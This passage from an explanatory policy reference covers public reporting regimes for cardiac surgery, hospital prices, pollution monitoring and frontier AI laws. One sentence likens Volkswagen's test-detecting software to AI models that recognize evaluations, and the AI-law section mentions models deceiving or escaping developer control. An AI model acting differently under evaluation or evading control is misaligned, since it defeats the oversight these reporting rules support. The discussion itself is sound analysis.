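So New York did better than the country as a whole, but a neighboring state kept up with it without publishing anything. Northern New England also credited its own quality program with reducing deaths. *Cardiac surgery report cards* (Shahian, Normand and colleagues, 2001) contrasts public reporting with confidential programs in which surgeons learn from each other's results. New York's data could have helped in both ways, since hospitals could study their own figures whether or not the public saw them.

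At one New York hospital with poor results, staff reviewed individual cases and traced the problem to a group of emergency patients with particular risk factors. The hospital changed how it treated them, and its results improved. The data made that discovery possible, and publication may have made the review more urgent, though we can't tell how much from one case.

Cutler and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of publicity by comparing hospitals within New York from 1991 to 1999. When the state publicly identified a hospital as having significantly high mortality, the hospital's adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points over the next year. This brought these hospitals from an average of 3.8 percent to close to the state average of about 2.6 percent. The improvement lasted into the third year.

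As with the mortgage lawsuits, part of the improvement may be due to chance, since hospitals tend to improve after an unusually bad period anyway. The state published its reports two or three years after the operations they covered, so some of the recovery could have happened before the results were public. But if chance were the only cause, hospitals with especially good reports should have gotten worse afterward, and they showed little sign of that.

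Patients' choices put less pressure on hospitals than supporters of public reporting might have hoped. Chassin and colleagues found no movement away from hospitals with high death rates, which treated 8.7 percent of the state's bypass patients in 1989, while the equivalent group treated 9.5 percent in 1993. Cutler and colleagues, who had more years of data, found that hospitals with bad reports lost about five bypass patients a month in the first year, or a tenth of the average hospital's volume. Nearly all of the loss was among healthier patients, perhaps because they or their doctors had more time to look for another hospital.

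### The patients who did not get surgery

A surgeon can also lower their death rate by turning away the patients most likely to die. Suppose 90 of a surgeon's patients each have a 2 percent risk of dying and the other ten each have a 12 percent risk. The expected death rate is 3 percent. If the surgeon stops operating on those ten, the expected rate falls to 2 percent with no improvement in skill. Risk adjustment should remove this advantage, but only if the form records what made those ten patients risky, and a surgeon who has examined a patient usually knows more about the patient's risk than the form records.

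Mason and Street describe an anonymous survey in which 62 percent of 104 New York heart surgeons said they had refused at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting. In a Pennsylvania survey, 63 percent of heart surgeons said they were less willing to operate on severely ill patients. Among heart specialists who refer patients to surgeons, 59 percent said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

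Surveys can't show how many patients missed an operation or what happened to them. Data on bypass operations can't either, because they leave out patients who were turned away. An earlier New York study that found no bias against high-risk patients had this flaw, since it included only people who had received surgery.

Dranove and colleagues dealt with the problem by starting with heart attack patients. Almost everyone who survives the first moments of a heart attack goes to a hospital, whether or not the state publishes surgeons' results, and some of these patients then need a bypass. They followed Medicare patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994 and compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania after publication with changes in other states over the same period. They measured how sick patients were by their hospital spending in the year before the heart attack.

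Between 1990 and 1994, this earlier spending fell by 7 percent among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but hardly changed among those in the other states. Among heart attack patients, it rose by 8 to 9 percent in both groups of states. So bypass patients in the two reporting states had become healthier relative to those elsewhere, while heart attack patients had not.

The main estimates for heart attack patients were:

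| Outcome within a year | Patients with no hospital stay in the year before | Patients with a hospital stay in the year before |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | Up 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, from about 15% | Almost no change, from about 9% |
| Angioplasty (opening the artery with a balloon) | No clear change | Down 1.5 to 1.7 points, from about 9% |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 points | Up about 2 points, from about 9% |
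| Death | No clear change | Up 0.8 points or no clear change, depending on the start date used for New York |

One benefit of reporting was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which were probably better equipped to treat them. But hospital spending also rose, and Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports had left patients and society worse off in the short run.

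The study's evidence that reporting changed who got surgery is more convincing than its evidence that reporting harmed sicker patients. The change in surgery agrees with what surgeons said in the surveys and holds up when the comparison includes only three nearby states. The harm is harder to explain. Heart failure increased by more than angioplasty fell, so the missing angioplasties could not account for the whole increase even if each had led to a case of heart failure. Heart attack patients also waited longer for treatment, and Dranove and colleagues suggest that medical practice changed in other, unobserved ways. Because only two states had reporting, an unrelated change in their hospitals could have contributed. The data also end in 1994, too early to capture any long-run improvement as hospitals and surgeons adapted.

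Cutler and colleagues found no drop in high-risk operations at the hospitals with bad reports. This is consistent with the earlier result because they compared hospitals that were all subject to public reporting. If every surgeon in New York had become more cautious, their method would not have detected the change.

The two sets of records conflict on whether bypass patients were getting sicker. In New York's own data, their expected death rate rose by about a third from 1989 to 1992. In the Medicare data, bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania were getting healthier over roughly the same period. The difference could come partly from which patients each dataset includes, since Medicare data covers mainly people over 65. The Medicare data's measure of health, earlier hospital spending, is also crude, and about 70 percent of the heart attack patients had none.

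But hospitals could influence the list of risk factors much more easily than the Medicare bills, because they filled in the list themselves, knowing it would affect their published scores. The bills dated from before the operation and were created for another purpose. So at least part of the increase in recorded risk was probably a change in how hospitals recorded it. US regulators also turned to records kept for another purpose when they began taking nursing homes' staffing figures from payroll records.

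The studies support a real fall in deaths among people who had bypass surgery in New York, though a smaller one than the 41 percent figure suggests. Publication probably led the worst hospitals to improve and surgeons to avoid some very sick patients. The evidence is too weak to say whether it prevented more deaths than it caused. Researchers could not have reached these conclusions from the adjusted death rates alone. They needed the actual and expected rates separately, as well as data on patients who never had the operation.

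New York has continued to publish death rates. *Association Between Cardiac Surgeons' Number of Years in Practice and Surgical Outcomes* used the state's results for 2014 to 2016, which list each surgeon's observed, expected and adjusted rates. The state also counts deaths up to 30 days after surgery, even if the patient has gone home, so a hospital can't improve its score by discharging a dying patient early.

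### Hospital prices

American hospitals have many prices for the same treatment because each hospital negotiates separately with each insurer. This complicates price reporting, even though prices, unlike death rates, need no adjustment for how sick the patients were. Hospitals long kept these prices confidential, but since 2021 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, has required hospitals to publish them online.

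Congress wanted the rule to help lower costs. Rising hospital prices contributed to a nearly 50 percent increase in private health plans' spending from 2012 to 2022, according to *Health Care Transparency* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress. An employer that could see what other insurers paid might demand lower prices.

The first price files were of little use for comparing hospitals because hospitals did not have to follow a common layout. Users first had to work out what each hospital's columns meant. CMS introduced a standard template in 2024, three years after the rule took effect. New York, by contrast, had defined its fields before it published any results.

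Prices published in a common layout still can't be compared directly if hospitals charge in different ways. Suppose one hospital has agreed to charge an insurer $28,000 for a knee replacement, another charges 55 percent of its normal bill, and a third charges $7,000 per day. All three could file these terms accurately in the same template. To find the cheapest, a reader would still need to know the second hospital's normal bill and how long patients stay at the third.

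CMS follows up when a hospital leaves out required data, but health plans and employers told GAO that they also doubted the accuracy of the data hospitals did publish. Unusually high or low prices, for example, made the files less useful. GAO recommended that CMS assess whether the files were complete and accurate enough to be usable.

Hospitals must affirm that their price files are true, accurate and complete. In a later request for public comments, CMS described this affirmation as assurance that a hospital had made a good-faith effort, and asked how it could better ensure that the files were accurate. New York's auditors compared hospitals' filings with patients' medical records, whereas a signed statement gives outsiders nothing comparable to check.

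The Peterson Center on Healthcare's *Center Responds to RFI on Hospital Price Transparency* (2025) gave CMS examples of inaccurate files and asked it to consider requiring the volume of services along with the prices. Without volumes, readers can't calculate the average price per patient. If a hospital charges one insurer $20,000 for an operation and another $40,000, the average of the two prices is $30,000. But if it treated five patients at the lower price and 500 at the higher one, the average per patient is about $39,800. An employer learns very little from a low price for an operation that the hospital almost never does for that insurer.

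Outsiders have still found ways to use the files. Hao, Rathi and Ross (2026) studied ten major cancer operations using prices from both hospitals and insurers. They asked whether hospitals with fewer resources, particularly those treating more disadvantaged patients, were less likely to comply with the rule. They also studied prices because lower payments for the same operations may be part of the reason such hospitals are short of money.

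If a hospital doesn't publish its price for an operation, the insurer's file may still include it, and if both publish a price, researchers can check whether they agree. With hospital files alone, the results would be distorted if some kinds of hospital were less likely to comply than others. For example, if poorly paid hospitals were the least likely to publish, hospitals would look better paid than they are, and the gap between rich and poor hospitals would look too small.

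Even complete and accurate prices would not explain why one hospital receives more than another for the same operation. The better-paid hospital might provide better care, treat more difficult cases or simply have more bargaining power.

Instead of collecting price files from thousands of hospitals, many researchers use a database compiled by the company Turquoise Health. Its collection method is proprietary, so researchers can't easily tell whether a price is missing because the hospital never published it or because the company failed to collect it. Some have checked the websites of a sample of hospitals to find out.

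The penalties for not publishing prices are modest for a large hospital. Hao and colleagues put the maximum fine at $2 million a year, which is 0.2 percent of revenue for a hospital that takes in $1 billion. A hospital that would lose more than that in negotiations if its prices became public has a financial reason to pay the fine. Hao and colleagues describe compliance as improved but still uneven.

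## How has emissions reporting helped outsiders catch polluters, and when has it misled them?

Hospitals know how many of their patients died. A factory often doesn't know how much of a chemical it released, because nobody measured what evaporated from its tanks or leaked from its valves. Anyone using pollution data therefore has to ask how the company arrived at the number. Three kinds of data that US law requires give quite different answers:

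| | Toxics Release Inventory | Power-plant chimney monitors | Refinery boundary monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| What companies report | Pounds of each chemical released in a year | Pollution leaving the chimney each hour | Benzene in the air at the edge of the site, over two weeks |
| Where the number comes from | Measurements if the company has them, otherwise estimates | Instruments in the chimney, with regular tests | Tubes that absorb benzene, which a laboratory analyzes |
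| What it can miss | Leaks the company underestimates or overlooks | Pollution that escapes elsewhere, or a faulty instrument | Short bursts, and pollution that passes above the tubes |

In all three cases the company, or a contractor it pays, produces the figure.

### Factories' estimates of their toxic releases

In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Two years later Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires larger US factories to report their releases of several hundred chemicals to air, water and land. Companies that had no measurements could file a reasonable estimate, and the law did not make them install new monitors.

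A factory can estimate how much of a chemical it releases by subtracting the amount it can account for from the amount it bought. Suppose a factory buys 100,000 pounds of solvent in a year. It calculates that 90,000 pounds left in its products and 8,000 in waste drums, so it reports that the other 2,000 evaporated. If the figure for products is 900 pounds too high, an error of about 1 percent, the true release is 2,900 pounds, 45 percent more than the factory reported.

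A company can also estimate a release by multiplying its number of valves and pumps by a published average leak rate. A factory that maintains them badly will then report the same release as a well-maintained factory with the same number of each. The company states on the form which kind of method it used for each estimate, so a reader can at least separate measurements from calculations.

The first figures were rough, but they got attention. In *Pollution as News*, Hamilton (1995) studied how investors and journalists responded when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) released the data in June 1989. After adjusting for the movement of the whole market that day, he found that publicly traded companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value. He also found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher emissions.

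Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies with the largest falls in share price later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries. Some companies acted before the news coverage. In 1988, shortly before its first filings became public, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 percent by the end of 1992.

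Reported releases of the original chemicals fell by almost half over about a decade, but actual releases fell by less. Supporters often cite the reported drop as one of the great successes of disclosure.

*Are Toxics Release Inventory Reductions Real?* (Natan and Miller, 1998) examined large reported reductions and found that some companies had reclassified recycling as part of the production process, which took the material out of their reported waste. Others had changed how they estimated a release. Either change could be legitimate, but neither reduced the amount of the chemical that reached the neighbors.

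Reporting thresholds can also make pollution appear to fall more than it has. A factory that merely uses a listed chemical generally has to report only if it uses at least 10,000 pounds a year. If it cuts its use from 10,500 pounds to 9,900 and its releases from 3,000 pounds to 2,850, its reported releases fall to zero. Bennear (2008), in *What Do We Really Know?*, estimated that this effect could explain up to 40 percent of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. An AI law with a threshold for training compute or revenue could create similar gaps if developers near the threshold drop in and out of the data.

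De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, checked the inventory against readings from EPA air monitors. If factories were releasing much less of a chemical, its concentration in the surrounding air should usually have fallen. For some chemicals, companies reported large reductions, but the monitors did not record similar drops.

This comparison can't identify which factories reported wrong numbers. Air monitors also pick up chemicals from traffic and from businesses too small to report, so an increase from those sources could hide a real reduction at a factory. De Marchi and Hamilton therefore added a second test that needed only the reported numbers.

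The test uses Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many kinds of data that range from very small to very large numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d* is:

share = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30 percent of the figures should begin with 1, 18 percent with 2 and only 5 percent with 9, because a quantity has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only 11 percent to get from 900 to 1,000. The first digits of made-up numbers tend to be more evenly spread.

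Companies' figures for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not fit the expected pattern, although the readings from EPA's monitors did. De Marchi and Hamilton took this as a sign that plants were reporting these two chemicals inaccurately.

That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone lied. Honest rounding to convenient numbers also distorts the digits. So can the reporting form, which has let companies report some small releases as ranges that appear in the public data as 5, 250 or 750 pounds. Analysts would have to remove these entries before testing for made-up numbers. They could not run the test on industry totals, because it requires individual filings.

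### Chimney monitors and the price of a missing hour

Power plants have less freedom to choose their numbers. Under the Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, a plant needs an allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide it emits. Companies can buy and sell allowances, so a company can profit by underreporting its emissions. Most coal plants have to measure the gas in their chimneys continuously and file the results for every hour.

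Operators test the instruments daily with gas of a known concentration. Once or twice a year, testers also measure emissions from the same chimney with separate instruments. A company can still cheat, but it has to tamper with equipment or records, which is riskier than choosing a favorable estimate.

When a monitor fails, EPA makes the plant file a substitute value, which gets higher as gaps get longer and more frequent. If missing hours counted as zero, a plant could save allowances by switching off its monitor, and if they counted as average, it could still do so by switching the monitor off whenever pollution was above average.

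The first step is to calculate "monitor data availability". This is normally the percentage of the plant's previous 8,760 operating hours (one year of nonstop operation) with valid readings, according to eCFR's *Determination of monitor data availability for standard missing data procedures*, the online text of the federal regulation.

The company then looks up the substitute value. The table shows the procedure for sulfur dioxide in eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate*. The last column applies it to a hypothetical plant that normally emits 400 parts per million:

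| Availability | Length of gap | Value the company must file for each missing hour | Hypothetical plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap | 400 |
| 95% or more | Over 24 hours | That average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 500 |
| 90% to below 95% | Up to 8 hours | Average of the hours just before and after the gap | 400 |
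| 90% to below 95% | Over 8 hours | That average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher | 550 |
| 80% to below 90% | Any | Highest reading in the last 720 valid hours | 700 |
| Below 80% | Any | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | 1,500 |

The 90th percentile is the level that the plant exceeded in only a tenth of those hours. If a gap lasts more than 24 hours, the higher value applies to the whole gap, including the first day.

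The company recalculates availability for every missing hour, so a plant can move down the table during a single long failure. Suppose the plant runs constantly and had a perfect record until its monitor broke. After 438 missing hours, or about 18 days, availability falls to 95 percent, and the substitute value then rises from 500 to 550. The substitute value rises to 700 after 36.5 days and to 1,500 after 73.

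If the company takes 80 days to repair the monitor, it reports an average of about 690 parts per million for that period. Its real emissions were 400 parts per million throughout, so it has to give up about 1.7 times as many allowances as it would have with a working monitor. By the end of the 80 days, it is giving up allowances for almost four tons for every ton it emits.

If a company misses the deadline for a required instrument test, its readings normally become invalid and it has to file substitute values, as it would if the monitor had broken. EPA explained this consequence when it issued a temporary rule to reduce plant workers' exposure to COVID-19. Because a late test can invalidate its readings, a company has a strong reason to test on time, even when no inspector is coming.

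Filling the gap with the highest values would be unfair to a plant with a working scrubber, which removes most of the sulfur dioxide before it reaches the chimney. The regulation therefore allows a lower number if the company can show that the scrubber was working properly during the gap. In the 80 to 90 percent band, for example, the plant can use its highest reading with the scrubber on.

Short gaps in monitoring data can hide pollution. A plant with an otherwise perfect record could lose up to 438 hours of data in a year, in gaps of a day or less, and fill each gap with the average of the hours just before and after it. If the scrubber broke down during those gaps, the filed data would not include the extra pollution. The regulation limits this by counting every lost hour against the monitor's availability, but that doesn't expose every suspicious gap.

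Companies seem to keep most monitors running. EPA's *Monitoring Insights* (2021) sorted substitute data by how likely they were to overstate emissions. Most fell into the high-likelihood group, but EPA considered the amount, 0.5 percent of all the data, insignificant.

Other reporting rules are less strict about missing data. Under several of the methods permitted by the greenhouse gas rule in the eCFR, a company that burns fuel can replace a missing value for the fuel's carbon content with the average of the valid values before and after the gap. The substitute does not become less favorable to the company as the gap gets longer, so the company has less reason to fix the problem quickly.

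Hourly data can also show whether a plant is using its pollution controls. In 2016 Maryland complained to EPA about 36 generating units at 19 power plants in five upwind states. The units had equipment to remove nitrogen oxides, which form smog, but the public records suggested that operators were not running it effectively in summer, when smog is worst. An annual total would have made this much harder to see.

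EPA rejected the petition in 2018, and a federal court upheld most of that decision. But in 2021 the agency tightened summer limits for power plants in 12 states, partly because it judged that the plants could make better use of their existing equipment.

### Benzene at the refinery boundary

Chimney monitors don't measure gas that escapes elsewhere. Refineries leak benzene, which can cause leukemia, from storage tanks, pipes and wastewater. Because these leaks are scattered over a large site, refineries had long estimated them, much as factories do for the Toxics Release Inventory.

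In 2015 EPA ordered refineries to measure benzene at their boundaries as well, starting in 2018. Workers place absorbent tubes around the site, collect them after two weeks and send them to a laboratory. The refinery then subtracts the lowest reading from the highest to exclude benzene that blew in from elsewhere. If the reading is 2 micrograms per cubic meter upwind and 14 downwind, the result for those two weeks is 12.

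A refinery whose results average more than 9 micrograms over a year has to find the cause and correct it. EPA based this "action level" on refineries' own emissions data. It modeled the concentration that each refinery's estimated emissions would produce at its boundary once the refinery complied with the new rule, then chose the highest. If the estimates were right and everyone complied, no refinery should have exceeded the action level.

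In February 2020 the Environmental Integrity Project, a campaign group, used the published readings to report that ten refineries had exceeded the action level in the year to September 2019. A refinery in Philadelphia had the highest average, at 49 micrograms, though it had closed after an explosion in June 2019. The Navajo refinery in Artesia, New Mexico, was at about four times the action level.

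The group could make these comparisons without sending anyone to a refinery, because every site used the same method and reported in the same units. Newspapers could tell residents about the refinery near their homes. With the older estimates, a company could have defended a low number by pointing to its calculations.

In January 2025 the owner of the Artesia refinery settled federal and state air pollution claims, agreeing to pay a $35 million penalty and spend about $137 million on improvements. The case covered many alleged violations, so the settlement can't be credited to the benzene readings alone, but those readings had given the public a clear measure of the problem years earlier.

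EPA said in 2024 that average benzene levels at refinery boundaries had fallen by about 30 percent since monitoring began. It is unclear how much of this the rule caused, because there is no comparable group of refineries without monitors. The drop is still better evidence than the fall in releases reported to the Toxics Release Inventory, because a company can't lower a measured concentration by changing what it counts as recycling.

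The rule did not always lead to quick repairs. EPA's inspector general reported in 2023 that benzene at 13 of the 18 refineries it examined had stayed above the action level for months after first exceeding it. Exceeding the level is not itself a violation, so a refinery can investigate, try a repair that doesn't work and still comply with the rule while its neighbors remain exposed.

### Checks from satellites and the road

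Air monitoring can mislead if polluters know when it will happen. Many American monitors for fine particles have run only every sixth day, on a schedule that EPA publishes in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to examine air quality on the other five days.

The satellite measured how much sunlight was blocked by particles in the air, whether or not the monitors on the ground were running. The six-day monitoring cycle fell on every day of the week equally often, so differences between weekdays and weekends could not explain a gap. Zou found that particle levels were about 1.6 percent lower on monitored days. The gap was larger when a city was at risk of violating federal limits, and it disappeared when monitors closed.

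The difference is small and doesn't prove that factories timed their pollution to avoid the monitors. Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days, which might have persuaded people to drive less. Either way, a regulator relying only on the monitors would have believed the air was cleaner than it usually was. Measuring daily or on random dates would remove most of the incentive to cut pollution only on monitored days.

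Continuous monitoring solves the timing problem but not the problem of who controls the instrument. *Quantifying Coal Power Plant Responses to Tighter SO2 Emissions Standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) examines plants that faced stricter sulfur dioxide limits from July 2014. The plants' own chimney monitors recorded a drop of about 14 percent in sulfur dioxide concentrations after the deadline.

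Karplus and colleagues then compared the monitor readings with satellite measurements of sulfur dioxide above the plants. Where the limits had tightened less, the satellite measurements fell broadly in line with the monitor readings. Where the new limits were strictest, plants reported large reductions that the satellite data didn't confirm. These plants had the hardest target to meet, so they had the most to gain from a false reading.

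Satellites measure all the sulfur dioxide above an area, so emissions from nearby factories can hide an improvement at a power plant. But that doesn't easily explain why the two records disagreed mostly where the rules were strictest. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat also found false readings, in that case from auditors whom the polluting factories had chosen and paid.

Volkswagen's cheating was harder to find because its cars passed the official test. US regulators measured new models in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed schedule of speeds. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research nonprofit, paid West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on ordinary roads. The council expected to show European regulators how clean American diesels could be.

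The university's engineers put portable instruments in the cars and measured their nitrogen oxide emissions on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, depending on the route, and a Passat emitted 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens had met the standard in the laboratory.

California regulators followed up with more tests and questions. In September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models, Volkswagen admitted that its software could recognize the official test. The software ran the pollution controls fully in the laboratory and reduced them on the road. In 2017 the company agreed to plead guilty to US criminal charges and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

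An auditor who compared Volkswagen's filings with its laboratory records could have found that they matched perfectly. The engineers discovered the problem because they tested the cars on the road instead of under laboratory conditions. Test conditions also matter when outsiders test AI models that can recognize when they are being evaluated. The road tests alone did not prove that the cars contained illegal software, but they gave Volkswagen a specific discrepancy to explain.

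### The proposal to end most greenhouse gas reporting

The United States may soon lose much of one of its largest emissions databases. The Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program requires about 8,200 large emitters to file annual reports, according to *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement* (Chemnick, 2026). The EPA has used the data to help compile the national greenhouse gas inventory.

In September 2025, EPA proposed permanently ending reporting for 46 categories of emitter. EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* would also suspend reporting for the remaining parts of the oil and gas industry until reporting year 2034. The agency argued that the program did not materially improve health or the environment and that ending it would save businesses up to $2.4 billion. The Attorneys General of North Dakota and 22 other states (2025) wrote in support.

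There is some evidence that the program reduced emissions. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, estimated that facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 percent after the data became public. He suggests that this was partly because managers could use competitors' filings to compare their own facilities with theirs.

EPA has not yet finalized the proposal, but it has twice postponed the reports for 2025. EPA's *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025* (2026) moved the deadline from March 31 to October 30, 2026. Environmental groups challenged the delay in court in April, according to Bloomberg Government's *Green Groups Sue EPA Over Latest Greenhouse Gas Reporting Delay* (2026). On October 8, EPA (2026) moved the deadline again, to March 10, 2027.

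EPA said the second extension would give it more time to consider comments and let companies benefit from any changes it made for the 2025 reports. So in early December 2026, companies were still legally required to file, but their 2025 reports were not due for another three months. A company that waited might no longer have to file by then.

Many oil and gas companies publicly asked EPA to keep the program. But the industry was also pushing to weaken a revised method for calculating methane emissions, according to Santarsiero's reporting from public records in *Inside the Struggle to Dismantle America's Greenhouse Gas Data* (2026).

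The revised method could make a company look much worse even if its equipment hadn't changed. At a private meeting in 2023, an analyst warned of a "major PR headache" and asked how companies would explain the change to investors. In 2025 an industry consultant predicted that some companies' reported methane emissions would rise four to ten times. Another consultant later predicted that reported emissions would rise roughly 16 percent.

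These higher numbers might well be more accurate. *Assessment of Methane Emissions from the U.S. Oil and Gas Supply Chain* (Alvarez et al., 2018) used ground and aircraft measurements to estimate the industry's total emissions in 2015, and its figure was about 60 percent higher than the one in EPA's national inventory. The old method had probably hidden real pollution, just as the reclassification of factory recycling made some reductions look larger than they were.

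Emissions figures from different years also can't be compared directly if the calculation method changes between them. New York had the same problem when hospitals changed how they recorded risk. Requiring companies to calculate one year's emissions with both the old and new methods would show how much of a difference came from the method and how much from a change in emissions.

If EPA ends the program, outsiders will still have some data. Power plants in the Acid Rain Program monitor carbon dioxide under separate rules, and researchers can still use aircraft and satellites to look for methane. But for many other facilities, outsiders will no longer have a standard company-reported figure to compare with their measurements. They might detect a large methane leak without being able to show that the company had failed to report it.

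Carbon capture subsidies are another example. *Planned Treasury rule change could hide billions in CO2 tax credit claims*, by the energy finance research group IEEFA, explains that companies can claim a federal tax credit of $85 for each metric ton of carbon dioxide they capture at a facility and then store or use. Companies that store the gas currently report the amount to EPA, which reviews the reports and publishes the non-confidential volumes.

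A company that stored a million tons in a year could therefore claim $85 million. Tax claims are confidential, but an outsider could compare the company's public statements with the volume EPA published. According to IEEFA, the Treasury's planned replacement for EPA reporting would let companies decide what to make public, so a company could receive the same $85 million without publishing how much carbon dioxide it had stored.

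## What must frontier AI developers disclose today, and what can outsiders do with it?

Three states have given frontier AI developers their first legal duties to report on safety. California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

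*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) includes a finding that "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers is required". But the law has no standard form for test results. Each company still decides which tests to run and how to describe them.

### What the rules require

The California, New York and Illinois laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later rounds of training. Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Much of the rest of the wording is nearly the same in all three laws, as the texts in AGORA, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* show. The European Union's main equivalent is its General-Purpose AI Code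 of Practice, published in 2025.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 | Fines possible from August 2, 2026 |
| Who | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same | Companies that sign, for models presumed risky above 10^25 operations |
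| What the public gets | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries and a redacted audit report | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| What only government gets | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports | Same | Same | Full framework and model reports; incident reports |
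| Incidents | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm; some deception by a model | Same | Same | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or cybersecurity |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Same as New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other legal duties | Same | Same | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
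| Outside checks | No required audit | No required audit | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of most models |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The state laws address "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also cause the harm by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

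When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of these risks and the results. It must also say how far it involved outside evaluators and what else it did to follow its safety framework. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish seven basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, the languages it supports and the developer's web address.

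None of the state laws requires developers to disclose the facts that made it possible to compare Developers A and B in the hypothetical filing near the start of this reference: the number of attempts, the model version, the spending limit and whether safeguards were on. Developer A could summarize its 20 attempts as "the model does not reach our danger threshold" and have a good argument that it had complied. It can also put the summaries inside a system card, so its publications may look the same as they did before the law.

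A company that redacts a published document must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. This is more than readers of a voluntary system card usually get. But California law doesn't require anyone to compare the full version with the redacted one.

Large developers must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must do this every three months by default. In California a developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York and Illinois the state agency has to agree to it. The phrase "any assessment" creates a perverse incentive. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that if a law makes companies report their risk assessments without setting minimum requirements for them,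 a company has a reason to do fewer or weaker ones.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, the same share that a hospital with $1 billion in revenue would pay in the maximum fine for failing to publish its prices. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts and report incidents, but the penalties for not doing so apply only to large developers.

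Illinois comes closest to requiring the kind of filing that mortgage lenders make. It requires the summaries of risk assessments to be in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". That will help researchers collect them, but the law doesn't list the fields the file should contain, so a developer could still submit a vague paragraph instead of a table of results.

From 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by a third party that the developer chooses and pays. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must report whether the company substantially complied with the law. Compliance includes following the company's own safety framework and not making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The audit could reveal that a company described a test incorrectly, but it would do less about a weak test described accurately, because the company writes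 the framework it is audited against.

New York does not require an audit, but its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could define standard fields without a new law. New York also requires somewhat more in the safety framework, which must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

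The EU code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign, such as Meta, have to show it some other way. A company that signs sends the EU's AI Office a full report on a model before releasing it in Europe, but may only have to publish a summary. European officials should see much more about how a developer tested its model than California's officials do, but the public may not see more.

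### Could a federal law replace these?

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the frontier AI bills before it. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and California's law remains in force.

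All three states allow their officials to recognize a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers can then comply with the federal rule instead. New York would still require a copy of each incident report. Illinois would accept only a federal system that also requires independent audits. Congress could still override the state laws, and by its own terms, California's law does not apply where federal law preempts it.

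### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

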